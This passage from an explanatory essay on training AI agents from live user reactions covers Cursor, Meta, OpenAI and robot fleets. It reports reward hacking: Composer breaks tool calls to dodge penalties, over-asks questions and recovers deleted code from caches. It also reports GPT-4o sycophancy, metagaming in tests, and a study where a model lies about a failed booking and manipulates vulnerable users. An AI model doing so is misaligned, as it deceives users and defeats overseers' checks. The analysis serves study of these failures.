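Behdin and colleagues start from the world's tendency to change after a model's release. They name four kinds of change, which the library's fee program can illustrate:

- The agent changes its own surroundings. Once it has written half the program, its later tasks involve code in its own style.
- The surroundings change independently, as when a new version of the programming language alters how dates work.
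- The goals change. The library might abolish late fees and want the agent to look for code that still charges them.
- New situations arise that no finite training period covered.

They conclude that an agent should keep learning wherever its setting is too complex to master in advance and a reward is still available after release. They call this "measurable deployment". A program that plays perfect checkers falls outside it, because learning can't improve its results. In their small demonstration, a controller that had stopped learning failed as friction built up in a pendulum's joint, while one that kept learning maintained its performance.

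Some of the commercial evidence for training on live use comes from Lyft, which in 2021 began using reinforcement learning to match drivers with riders and updating the system from the results of its matches. Each match moves a driver across the city and so changes which matches are possible next. Lyft tested the system by alternating between policies in live operation. Drivers completed millions more rides a year, and annual revenue rose by more than $30 million.

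Behdin and colleagues argue that periodic retraining is a limited form of adaptation, because engineers decide when and how the model changes, so it can adapt only to changes they have noticed. They also dispute that a frozen model is safer, since a model tested under old conditions may fail under new ones. For a model that keeps learning, they recommend constant monitoring and a fallback version that the company can switch on if the model misbehaves.

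Behdin and colleagues present Cursor Tab as a success for continual learning. Like Composer's loop, it falls somewhere between the two approaches. New versions appear within hours, but engineers still write the reward, choose the tests and repair the training when it goes wrong. The argument from change supports updating a model often. It supports using users' reactions to drive those updates only if the company can trust the reward, a condition that Behdin and colleagues also set.

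### Users as a check on cheating

When an agent cheats on a benchmark, it gets a higher score, and Jackson and colleagues point out that nothing outside the benchmark reveals the problem. In live use, cheating that leaves the work undone is likely to annoy users, who are trying to finish that work. Jackson and colleagues therefore treat each attempt to game the live reward as a bug report that helps them improve the training.

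Artificial training tasks can give an agent ways to cheat, as Cursor found with Composer 2.5. In some of the training, Cursor removed a feature from a working program and asked the agent to rebuild it. The agent once found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered the signature (the name and inputs) of a deleted function. This particular trick would be useless in live work, because a customer who asks for a new feature has no deleted original to recover. However, Cursor caught it with automated monitoring, which a company can use without training on users' reactions.

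Silver and Sutton make a similar claim about safety in general. If an agent's reward leads it to do harm, signs of human concern can be used to correct the reward before the harm grows, much as people revise one another's targets when they see someone gaming them. They add that learning from physical experience takes time, which may limit how quickly AI systems can improve themselves. They concede that agents acting alone over long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, that systems which move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret, and that correcting the reward through feedback is not guaranteed to work.

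The bug-report argument works only for cheating that users notice. Jackson and colleagues argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, a model that scores higher on it is better by definition.

### Cursor Tab

The first of Cursor's live loops trains Tab, its autocomplete feature, which handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor announced the version trained on users' live reactions in September 2025.

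Unwanted suggestions distract programmers. A company can reduce them by training a second model to predict whether the user will accept a suggestion, and hiding suggestions that will probably be rejected. Jackson and colleagues describe a filter of this sort in GitHub Copilot, which used 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. It hid any suggestion whose predicted chance of acceptance was below 15%. Cursor wanted Tab itself to learn when not to make a suggestion, since it already had detailed information about the code.

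The simplified reward from earlier, 0.75 for an acceptance, −0.25 for a rejection and 0 for silence, does this without any separate prediction. It is one case of a general rule. To make a model show suggestions only when the chance of acceptance p exceeds some threshold c, the company can pay 1 − c for an acceptance and −c for a rejection. The expected reward for showing a suggestion is then

p(1 − c) − (1 − p)c = p − c,

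which is positive exactly when p is above c. Cursor's example sets c at 0.25. A threshold of 15% would need rewards of 0.85 and −0.15, and would allow more suggestions through. The reward that Cursor actually uses also takes into account the size of a suggestion and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

Cursor can train Tab almost entirely on users' reactions to the current version because Tab handles 400 million requests a day. Each reaction carries little information, but about 33 million requests arrive in the roughly two hours Cursor needs to release a checkpoint and collect data for the next update.

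The new model shows 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accept a 28% larger share of them. These figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The table shows the calculation using the simplified reward and an assumed initial acceptance rate of 30%, since Jackson and colleagues don't give the real rate.

| | Previous model | New model |
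|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 100 | 79 |
| Accepted | 30 | 30.3 |
| Rejected | 70 | 48.7 |
| Total reward | 5.0 | 10.6 |

On these assumptions, the reward doubles, and nearly all the increase comes from 21 fewer rejections. That fits Cursor's aim of interrupting people less. The increase doesn't show that Tab got better at finding code people want, and the comparison with the previous model doesn't separate the effect of live training from the effects of other changes between the two models.

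Within weeks, an outside group, the developers of the training software RLinf, tried to reproduce the method. Their *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes modifying an open-source programming assistant to record whether a user accepted a suggestion within ten seconds. They had too few users to train on, so a language model scored each suggestion from 0 to 10 instead. On 1,000 test examples, a model with 1.5 billion weights improved from 4.5 to 6.9, above the 6.5 of an untrained model from the same family with 32 billion weights. The experiment shows that the software and the algorithm work, but it can't show that live users are a good source of reward, because a language model supplied both the training reward and the test scores. It also illustrates the advantage of companies that already have a popular product, since nobody else can collect comparable data.

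### Composer's five-hour cycle

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar loop for Composer. The reward is harder to define than Tab's because Composer takes many steps before the user reacts. Software in the editor records what users do, and Cursor's systems turn billions of tokens of interaction with the current checkpoint into rewards. The cycle takes about five hours, including the update and the tests.

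The short cycle keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Old data causes technical problems, and Jackson and colleagues also worry that a model trained on it will push a behaviour past the point where users benefit. For example, users might like shorter explanations, but only up to a point. Reactions to an old, wordy version of the model would keep rewarding brevity after the new version had become terse, whereas fresh reactions would show that it had gone too far.

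Cursor measured the effect in an A/B test, giving users different versions and comparing the results. It tested Composer 1.5 in Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model for the user.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency, the wait for a response | −10.3% |

These three changes are the most direct public evidence that a live loop can improve an agent. All three are improvements, but they are small. If they are relative changes, as the latency figure must be, a 60% share of edits staying in place would rise to about 61.4%, and 100 dissatisfied messages would fall to about 97.

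Jackson and colleagues don't report confidence intervals, the number of users or the length of the test. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the differences, because a company of Cursor's size could collect the roughly 10,000 independent edits per group needed to distinguish 60% from 61.4%. The percentages are harder to interpret, because an agent can increase the share of its edits that survive by avoiding difficult ones, as Composer at one point learned to do. Latency fell the most, but a company can reduce it without using data on users' reactions. For instance, Cursor's simulated training for Composer 2 applies a penalty that rises with the number of tokens, tool calls and turns.

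The results also come from short tasks. Users usually react within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit, so a five-hour cycle can include both the work and the response. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for longer and to return to the user only every few hours. Users would then react less often, but to finished work instead of a single edit. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that Cursor was shortening the cycle while it found stable settings, and would have to lengthen it again as tasks grew. Nobody has yet shown that the method works as well when an agent takes a day to finish a task.

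Jackson and colleagues also plan to train versions for particular organisations or kinds of work. A company with unusual coding conventions could get an agent trained on its own developers' reactions, which a general simulation can't supply.

### Robot fleets

The mismatch argument is stronger for robots than for coding agents. A copied computer runs a program much as the original does, but a simulated hand may misjudge friction or weight, and real joints wear out. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model on the shared experience of 16 two-armed robots made by the Chinese company AGIBOT. The eight tasks included restocking groceries, making cocktails and brewing tea, and the longest took three to five minutes. After training, the robots succeeded in 95% of attempts on average. Learning on the robots typically took only a few hours.

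A fleet of 16 robots collects too little new data to discard old data as Cursor does. If an attempt takes four minutes, the fleet makes at most 240 attempts an hour, compared with Tab's millions of requests. The method therefore starts with demonstrations and recordings of earlier attempts, then mixes in new attempts as the robots work. People sometimes step in, and the system learns from these interventions as well as from successes and failures.

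The reward is 1 if the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise, so it doesn't identify which movements mattered. A separate model called a critic learns to estimate Q(s, a), the reward to expect after action a in situation s. If the tea is likely to spill after a certain grip, the critic learns to give that grip a low value, even though the spill comes minutes later. The method also learns how the values of the recorded actions are distributed in each situation. An average could hide a rare grip that works well, so the method uses a quantile of the distribution, such as the value that only a tenth of the actions exceed.

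The critic then reshapes the robot's policy towards

π*(a | s) ∝ π_β(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/λ),

where π_β is the starting policy and λ controls how far the new one may move from it. Suppose that the starting policy is equally likely to choose two grips, with values of 0.6 and 0.4. If λ is 0.1, the target policy prefers the better grip by a factor of e², or about 7.4. A larger λ would keep the two closer together.

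*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a larger system with up to 96 robots. People first teach the robots through demonstrations and corrections, and the robots then learn from their own successful movements. When a robot fails, the system takes up to three seconds of the recording from just before the end of the attempt, finds the most similar moments in successful attempts (typically ten), and trains on those more often. This lets the robots learn from failures without the large negative rewards that can destabilise training.

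On each of five tasks, the trained models succeeded in 93.3% to 99.2% of 120 trials, on two robots that had supplied none of the training data. In phone packaging, successes rose from 95 to 118 out of 120. Larger fleets generally did better, but each robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets also collected more data. It is therefore unclear whether variety among the robots helped or only the extra data did.

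Results from both fleets support the claim that a shared model can improve through its own work in the physical world. They are weaker evidence for learning from users, because the reward was task success. In the 96-robot system, human operators labelled every attempt and reset the scene afterwards. A household robot would have to learn from people who seldom say whether it did a task well.

### A finishing stage for agents that already work

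Even Cursor uses live training only on an agent that is already good. When Sequoia Capital asked why the company didn't skip simulation, Cassano answered that people won't use a bad model, and so won't provide the reactions that could improve it. The model first has to learn to reason, call tools and write correct code in simulation. The live stage is also inefficient, because each update needs a large batch of data from the current version, and processors sit idle while it arrives. Mistakes do more harm in the live stage, too, because a strange experiment wastes a customer's time rather than just computing time. Dzhulgakov compared the live stage to the cherry on top of a cake, and Cassano hoped it would one day become a larger part of training.

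Cursor's largest published gains have come from the simulated stage of training, although benchmark points and A/B percentages measure different things. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, up from 44.2% for Composer 1.5, and the technical report credits further training on code followed by reinforcement learning in simulated sessions. The announcement of Composer 2.5 attributes that model's improvement to larger-scale training, harder environments and new learning methods, and doesn't mention the live loop.

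The balance may change now that Cursor has more resources. In August, the company announced that SpaceX had completed its acquisition, which gives Cursor far more computing power for training (Cursor, 2026). More processors would help with both simulation and live use, but the supply of user reactions still depends on how many people use the product and how long their tasks take.

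## The case for training without live rewards

The main argument for keeping users' reactions out of the reward is about oversight, and it would hold even if live data were plentiful. In a simulation, the company's designers choose the reward, can check how each score was produced, and can rerun a task after changing something. In live use, the reward depends on who uses the product and which pages the agent visits. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* bases its warning about the reward implicit in users' choices on this contrast. It calls that reward an "opaque reward function", whereas designers can write safety constraints into an explicit one. Corrêa and colleagues want researchers to study these implicit rewards "as a top priority", though they don't call for an end to such training.

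Several designs fall between a closed loop and using no live data. A middle view is that live data is acceptable as long as users' reactions don't directly set the reward.

| Design | What live use supplies | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Closed loop | Requests and reactions | A formula applied to the reactions |
| Frozen judge | Requests and reactions | A separate model that interprets reactions and never changes during training |
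| Separate graders | Requests | Paid graders, or a model with a written rubric |
| Replay before release | Requests, for testing only | Nothing from live use |
| Full simulation | Nothing | Tests and rules that the company writes |

### Choosing and inspecting the reward

Designers who write their own reward can choose what it measures and adjust it during training, as Cursor did with Composer 2. Cursor scored each simulated session on whether the code was correct, succinct and in line with good engineering practice. It added smaller rewards for style and communication, and penalties for habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. Engineers also watched for side effects during training, and Cursor added further rewards when it saw them. At one point the model started to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, and at another it used the terminal almost exclusively.

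The penalty for long sessions shows how precisely designers can state a preference. Let x be a weighted total of the tokens, tool calls and turns in a session. The penalty is

C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1] / [k(1 − q)],

where k and q control how the curve bends. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, values chosen here for easy arithmetic, the first 3 units of effort cost 2 points, the next 5 units cost another 2, and the next 7 cost 2 more. The agent therefore has a strong reason to be quick on an easy task, where users notice every extra step, and a weaker one to cut a hard task short.

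For Composer 2.5, Cursor also corrected individual mistakes within sessions that ran to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the agent called a tool that didn't exist, for example, the error barely changed the final reward. Cursor inserted a hint at that point listing the available tools. For that turn only, it then trained the model without the hint to imitate the model with the hint.

In a live loop the company also writes the formula that turns reactions into rewards, so the contrast is partly a matter of degree. It is sharper when the company wants to repeat a task. Suppose designers decide the library agent should leave the receipts alone. In simulation, they can write a test for the receipt function, train again, and compare a hundred new attempts with a hundred old ones. With the live log, they can recalculate the old session's score under a new formula, but they can't find out how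 the developer would have reacted to a different edit.

A reward that designers control can still be flawed. In tasks that Cursor had designed itself, Composer 2.5 cheated with the cache-file trick and also by translating a compiled Java program back into readable code to reconstruct an outside company's programming interface. Designers can inspect such a reward but may not disclose it to the public. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Cassano declined to describe the reward signal for Composer 2.

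### Copying the product

A reward in simulation is useful only if the simulated work resembles the real work. Composer 2 trained on virtual computers that could each run a full development environment, including a browser. One cluster managed hundreds of thousands of them and could start more than 500 a second. Cursor could save a machine's files and memory mid-session and start a copy from that point. All internet traffic went through a service that restricted what the agent could reach, which limited the damage a failed experiment could do outside the training environment. A company can use the same kind of control to restrict which outside pages can influence training, although an agent that searches the open web still reads text written by strangers.

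Cursor sometimes deliberately made its copy of the product differ from the real one. To teach precision, it checked the agent's tool calls more strictly than in production. It also removed some tools. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5, the open model Cursor started from.

This approach needs a lot of hardware and a supply of realistic tasks. The production run used GPUs in three regions and CPUs in four. Coding suits the approach unusually well because GitHub has a huge number of programs that a company can turn into practice environments. Even so, Cassano told Sequoia Capital that some tasks are awkward to set up. For example, an agent that changes the structure of a database needs a working database to test the change.

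### Simulated users

A copied computer does not include the person who uses it. One remedy is to give a language model a customer's goal and have it write the customer's side of the conversation. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) noted that direct comparisons of these simulated users with real people "remain scarce". Two groups have since made the comparison on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves customers of an airline or a shop and a program checks the final state of the database.

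In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 tasks and ran the same tasks with 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Most of the general-purpose models used as simulators made the agent's job easier because they gave complete information without being asked and seldom expressed annoyance. The table compares the people's messages with those of one simulator, GPT-4o.

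| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

More capable models did not reliably behave more like people. On a 0-to-100 index of resemblance to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of participants scored 92.7 when compared with one another. In a trial on 50 tasks, a prompt based on the findings about how people behave made some of GPT-5-mini's habits more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

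The choice of simulator also affects the result. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept the agent fixed and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate on the shop tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. The study then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of the tasks. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had passed in three of the five.

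Chance may explain part of the gap on the hardest tasks. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing five attempts in a row, so some tasks that looked impossible in simulation were probably just difficult. Chance is a less obvious explanation for differences between groups of people. The gap between simulated and real success rates averaged 11.7 percentage points for American participants who spoke Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

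Both experiments measured how simulators distort a test, and neither trained an agent. Training with cooperative simulated customers could plausibly produce an agent that handles impatient or vague people badly, but the size of that effect is unknown. The participants were also acting out instructions, not dealing with their own orders or flights. The results support Jackson and colleagues' claim that simulating users "unavoidably introduces modeling error", but they don't show that this error is larger than the error in users' reactions.

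### Real requests, paid judges

A company can avoid inventing requests and still keep users' reactions out of most of the reward. Meta did this for a product that lets people create and chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of its model, eight of them released after the public launch in July 2024. Meta sampled and filtered real conversations, then had trained annotators compare alternative responses. A preference model learned to give the chosen response y₊ a higher score r than the rejected one y₋, by maximising

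log σ(r(y₊) − r(y₋)).

σ is the same function as in DPO, so if the first response scores 1 point higher than the second, an annotator would prefer it with 73% probability. These scores became the main reward in reinforcement learning.

Nie and colleagues tested five user signals, including emoji reactions and written feedback. They found the signals "inherently noisy despite extensive filtering", whereas the company could control the quality and mix of annotators' judgements. They used only two of the five, a thumbs up and whether the user kept talking, to help select examples for fine-tuning. They regard reinforcement learning on user signals as an open research question.

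Paid annotation has problems too. Annotators disagree about which response is more engaging, so Nie and colleagues could not see clearly whether a preference model had improved without using cases on which three annotators agreed. The judgements also go out of date, so Meta had to keep buying new labels. A preference model trained on data up to September 2024 predicted annotators' choices correctly 72.5% of the time on September's conversations but only 57.2% of the time on October's, and guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

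The model can also exploit a reward based on trained annotators. For version 12, the preference model trained on user conversations favoured the new version over the old one in 70.7% of comparisons, but a second preference model, trained on internal conversations, favoured it in only 43.7%. After release, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a large gap between the two win rates as a warning and aims to keep both below 65%.

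Meta's design reduces users' influence over the training but doesn't remove it. The company tested every release on live users for a week and judged it by how often and how much they used the product. Seven of eight releases raised engagement. Users' behaviour therefore helped Meta choose between versions of the model, even though Meta rarely used it to score individual responses. Higher engagement may not mean that users got what they wanted.

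Nie and colleagues also trained the same checkpoint on two sets of conversations, one from the latest version's traffic and one from older versions' traffic. Training on the newer set led to 10.6% more engagement per active user. A company that replaces users' reactions with paid judgement may therefore still want to release often, if only to collect new requests. However, these results come from social chat, where most responses are a few sentences long and few involve tools.

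### Rubrics and frozen judges

Paid graders can't read millions of agent sessions, so companies also use language models as judges. Dzhulgakov told Sequoia Capital that this works because judging is easier than creating. He suggested separate judges for separate criteria, such as style and factual accuracy, since a single judge can make mistakes when it weighs everything at once. He prefers to have a program check the result where possible, because "the more verifiable your reward is the better". Human experts write the tasks and the criteria, which they can revise when the agent finds a loophole.

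A clear rule for success can still differ from what people value. In a study by Zhou and colleagues, participants considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's program marked as failures, and disagreed at least partly with the program in 33% of those it marked as successes. The participants weren't necessarily right, and later audits found faults in some of the benchmark's tasks and rewards. But a designer who relied on the program alone would not have seen the disagreement.

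Another approach uses a frozen judge, a model whose weights don't change, to decide which user reactions to trust. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested this with small agents that did 30 shopping tasks a day for simulated users and trained each night on the attempts the judge had accepted. The judge saw the request and the user's next message and action, but never the agent's work. It could label a reaction positive, negative or unclear, and the agent learned nothing from unclear reactions. Because the judge was frozen, the agent's training couldn't alter the standard, and Kongsilp could measure the judge's mistakes separately.

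An early version of the judge classified no more than 3% of negative reactions as positive on familiar kinds of task, but 8.1% on booking and ordering when that category was left out of its training. In use, it counted polite thanks as approval, and three of five agents collapsed after the first night of training. An improved version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, it kept four of five agents close to the results of training on true outcomes. By day 60, they had declined to the level of agents that judged their own work, apparently because clear verdicts were too scarce. Across 97 two-week runs, agents did worse the more failed attempts their judges had accepted, with a rank correlation of −0.81.

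A judge that relies on users' reactions also can't recover information the users don't have. On a second benchmark, where customers couldn't see whether the agent had done the job, 80% of the attempts the judge accepted were failures. Designers can test and replace the judge, but users still determine most of the information it receives.

### Replaying live traffic before release

The most cautious way to use live data is to test a model on it without training on it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe this approach in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. OpenAI takes de-identified conversations with an existing model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has an unreleased model write the next response. Automated graders look for new kinds of misbehaviour and count known ones. After release, the company runs the same graders on real traffic to check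 how well the simulation predicted the model's behaviour. Live data can still shape the model if engineers fix the problems they find, but a person decides what to change.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from users who allowed their data to be used for improving models. Among types of disallowed content whose frequency changed by at least half, simulating deployment correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 responses might be forecast to occur 15 times.

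For GPT-5.4, however, the method's forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each type of misbehaviour would stay as common as in the previous model. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the test system and the real one, which engineers can reduce. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, so the company still needs tests that search for rare and serious failures.

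Agents are harder to replay because their tools can change live systems, so testing an unreleased agent could cause the harm that the test was meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another language model simulate the tools for 120,000 sessions in which employees had used its coding agent, Codex. At first, a model asked to pick the real session out of a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. OpenAI then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to online services. This raised the figure to 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

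That result bears on Cassano's warning that models can recognise a fake environment and behave differently there. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it identified almost all sessions from conventional tests as tests, but gave that label to 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. They also found metagaming, which is reasoning about how overseers will judge or control the model, in 62% to 76% of sessions in two groups of alignment tests and in about 0.1% of real conversations. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) point out in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already affected the results of such tests.

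Realistic requests and tools can therefore remove many of the clues that reveal a simulation. But the evidence so far is from testing, not training, and a model that trains for long in the same replayed setting might learn to detect differences it missed at first. The replay also ends with the new model's turn, before the user responds. If a new checkpoint received the library developer's request, OpenAI's method could show that it still rewrote the receipt function, but a grader would have to decide whether the developer would have minded.

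## Do users' reactions measure what users want?

Cursor's argument for live rewards holds only if the reward "truly captures what users want", as Jackson and colleagues put it. Critics doubt that users' reactions capture this. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* notes that the preferences users reveal through their choices may differ from those they would state.

The library developer's session illustrates three ways a reaction might mislead. The reaction may be noisy, as when she closes the window to take a phone call and the log records an abandoned session. It may come too early, as when she keeps the new fee rule and learns a month later that it charges for days when the library is closed. The agent may also influence it, for instance if a confident report that everything works persuades her not to check.

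More data reduces the random error in users' reactions but not the bias. Suppose the reward for a session is r = v + b + e, where v is the real value of the work to the user, b is a bias that recurs across sessions, and e is random error. When rewards are averaged over n sessions, the standard deviation of the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If e has a standard deviation of 1, the average error over 10,000 sessions has a standard deviation of 0.01, and a bias of 0.05 is five times as large. Training pushes r up, and a model can raise r by raising either b or v.

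### Noise in users' reactions

Users rarely give explicit reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Meta trained its chat assistant on "love reactions", the heart emoji that users can attach to a response. Only about one message in 1,000 receives a heart. When Meta tested a new version on a million prompts, hearts rose by 9.7%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from under 1% to almost 19%.

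Written replies are more common but harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o-mini to find the user messages that commented on the previous answer. It found 36% of them, and 39% of the messages it flagged weren't feedback.

Some of the errors are also systematic. In one of the two collections that Liu and colleagues studied, the requests that led to praise were of lower quality than average. Many came from users who were trying to get the model to break its safety rules and praised it for harmful answers. Similarly, Meta's model for predicting hearts gave justified refusals lower scores because users seldom reward a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped.

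Liu and colleagues then tested whether such feedback improves a model. They first trained Vicuna, an open model with 7 billion weights, to favour answers that had drawn praise and avoid those that had drawn complaints. Its score on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, barely changed from 6.09. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, its score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 or 24.3, depending on the source of the conversations.

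Knowing what a user complained about was more useful than knowing only that the user had complained, but only on short questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to WildChat requests that had led to complaints, both with and without seeing the complaint. Vicuna scored 6.86 on MT-Bench when trained on the answers written with the complaint and 6.38 when trained on those written without it. On WildBench, the scores were 23.4 with the complaint and 28.0 without it. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear about what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow them less closely. Jin and colleagues got better results from complaints, but they relied on a reward model to discard poor rewrites.

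### Composer's two reward hacks

Composer twice learned to raise its reward without doing better work, both times by keeping likely failures out of its score.

The simpler trick involved tool calls, which are requests an agent writes in a fixed format to use a tool, such as a command to open a certain file. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid request. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer learned to deliberately write broken requests on tasks it was likely to fail, so that it would never receive a negative reward for them.

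To illustrate the incentive with invented numbers, suppose a success scores 1 and a failure scores −1, and Composer completes 90% of 60 easy tasks and 20% of 40 hard ones.

| | Tries every task | Breaks its tool calls on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 62 | 54 |
| Failures that count | 38 | 6 |
| Examples discarded | 0 | 40 |
| Average reward | 0.24 | 0.80 |

The average reward more than triples while users get less done. An honest attempt at a hard task receives an average reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while broken calls are discarded and contribute nothing to the update. Training therefore makes honest failures less likely, and since the probabilities of all responses add up to 1, broken calls become more likely.

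Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, a real attempt is the better choice on any task Composer has some chance of completing.

The other trick looked more like good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward depends on the edits it makes, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply.

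Jackson and colleagues don't explain the quirk, but a simple formula has the same effect. Say that an undone edit costs 1, while a kept edit and a question both earn 0. If the user keeps an edit with probability p, making the edit earns −(1 − p) on average. Even an edit with a 95% chance of survival earns −0.05, so asking another question always pays better. One repair would be to give 0.5 for a kept edit. The average becomes

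0.5p − (1 − p) = 1.5p − 1,

which is positive when p is above two-thirds. The agent then edits when it is fairly sure and asks when it isn't. Cursor says only that it modified the reward function to stabilise the behaviour.

These cases partly support the claim that each attempted hack becomes a bug report, since both exposed a fault in the scoring that Cursor then fixed. However, Cursor found the excess of questions through monitoring, not through the reward. The rule that discarded examples with broken calls also discarded any sign that those users were annoyed. Cursor had similarly caught side effects in simulated training by watching what the model did. So finding these faults seems to depend less on having real users than on measuring something besides the reward.

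Both tricks also left work undone, which gives users a reason to complain. A trick that users enjoy gives them no such reason.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up signal

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it favoured answers that would please users over candid ones. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

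OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small shift in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while the thumbs data gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If thumbs carry 20% of the weight, the candid answer wins by 0.88 to 0.82. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.84 to 0.76. (These figures are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published its weights.)

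Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but their concern was mainly about tone and style, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. OpenAI chose the users' approval over the testers' impressions and launched, which it later called the wrong decision.

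The rollout ran from Thursday, April 24 to Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's A/B test failed because it relied on the same kind of user reactions as the reward, a problem that applies to other live loops. OpenAI judged the test by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users prefer flattery in the moment, a reward and a test that are both based on their ratings will favour the flattering model. Cursor's published A/B results for Composer have some of the same weakness, because they measure whether users keep edits and how they reply, which are the sort of reactions Cursor also trains on.

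The episode doesn't isolate the effect of thumbs data, because OpenAI changed several things at once, and it described its explanation as an early assessment. OpenAI found the problem within days, partly from user feedback, which gives some support to the idea that live use exposes bad behaviour. But by then the release had already reached users of ChatGPT, which had about 500 million users a week.

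OpenAI proposed different remedies in its two accounts. In the earlier one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In the later one, it added checks that don't depend on users' approval, committing to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a launch over the model's behaviour even when A/B results look good.

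### Simulated users and targeted manipulation

Several months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced more extreme behaviour in simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they used another language model to play the users and rate each conversation. Over several rounds, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on these ratings.

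In one of the four settings, a user asked an agent to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the agent admitted the error. Within a few rounds, the agent learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In the other settings, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted encouragement, to play down the risks of harmful choices, and to agree with extreme political views.

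Few real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a group in which only 2% of users were open to such manipulation. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character, and it encouraged harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else sound advice.

The average reward is highest when the model splits its behaviour this way. Suppose every user gives either 1 or −1, and the vulnerable 2% reward harmful encouragement while the other 98% reward sound advice. Giving everyone sound advice yields an average reward of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, giving everyone harmful encouragement yields −0.96, and giving each group what it rewards yields 1. The gain from 0.96 to 1 is so small that someone looking only at the average over all users could easily miss what changed.

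Standard tests did miss it. On benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original. Two attempts to prevent the behaviour had limited success:

- Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was.
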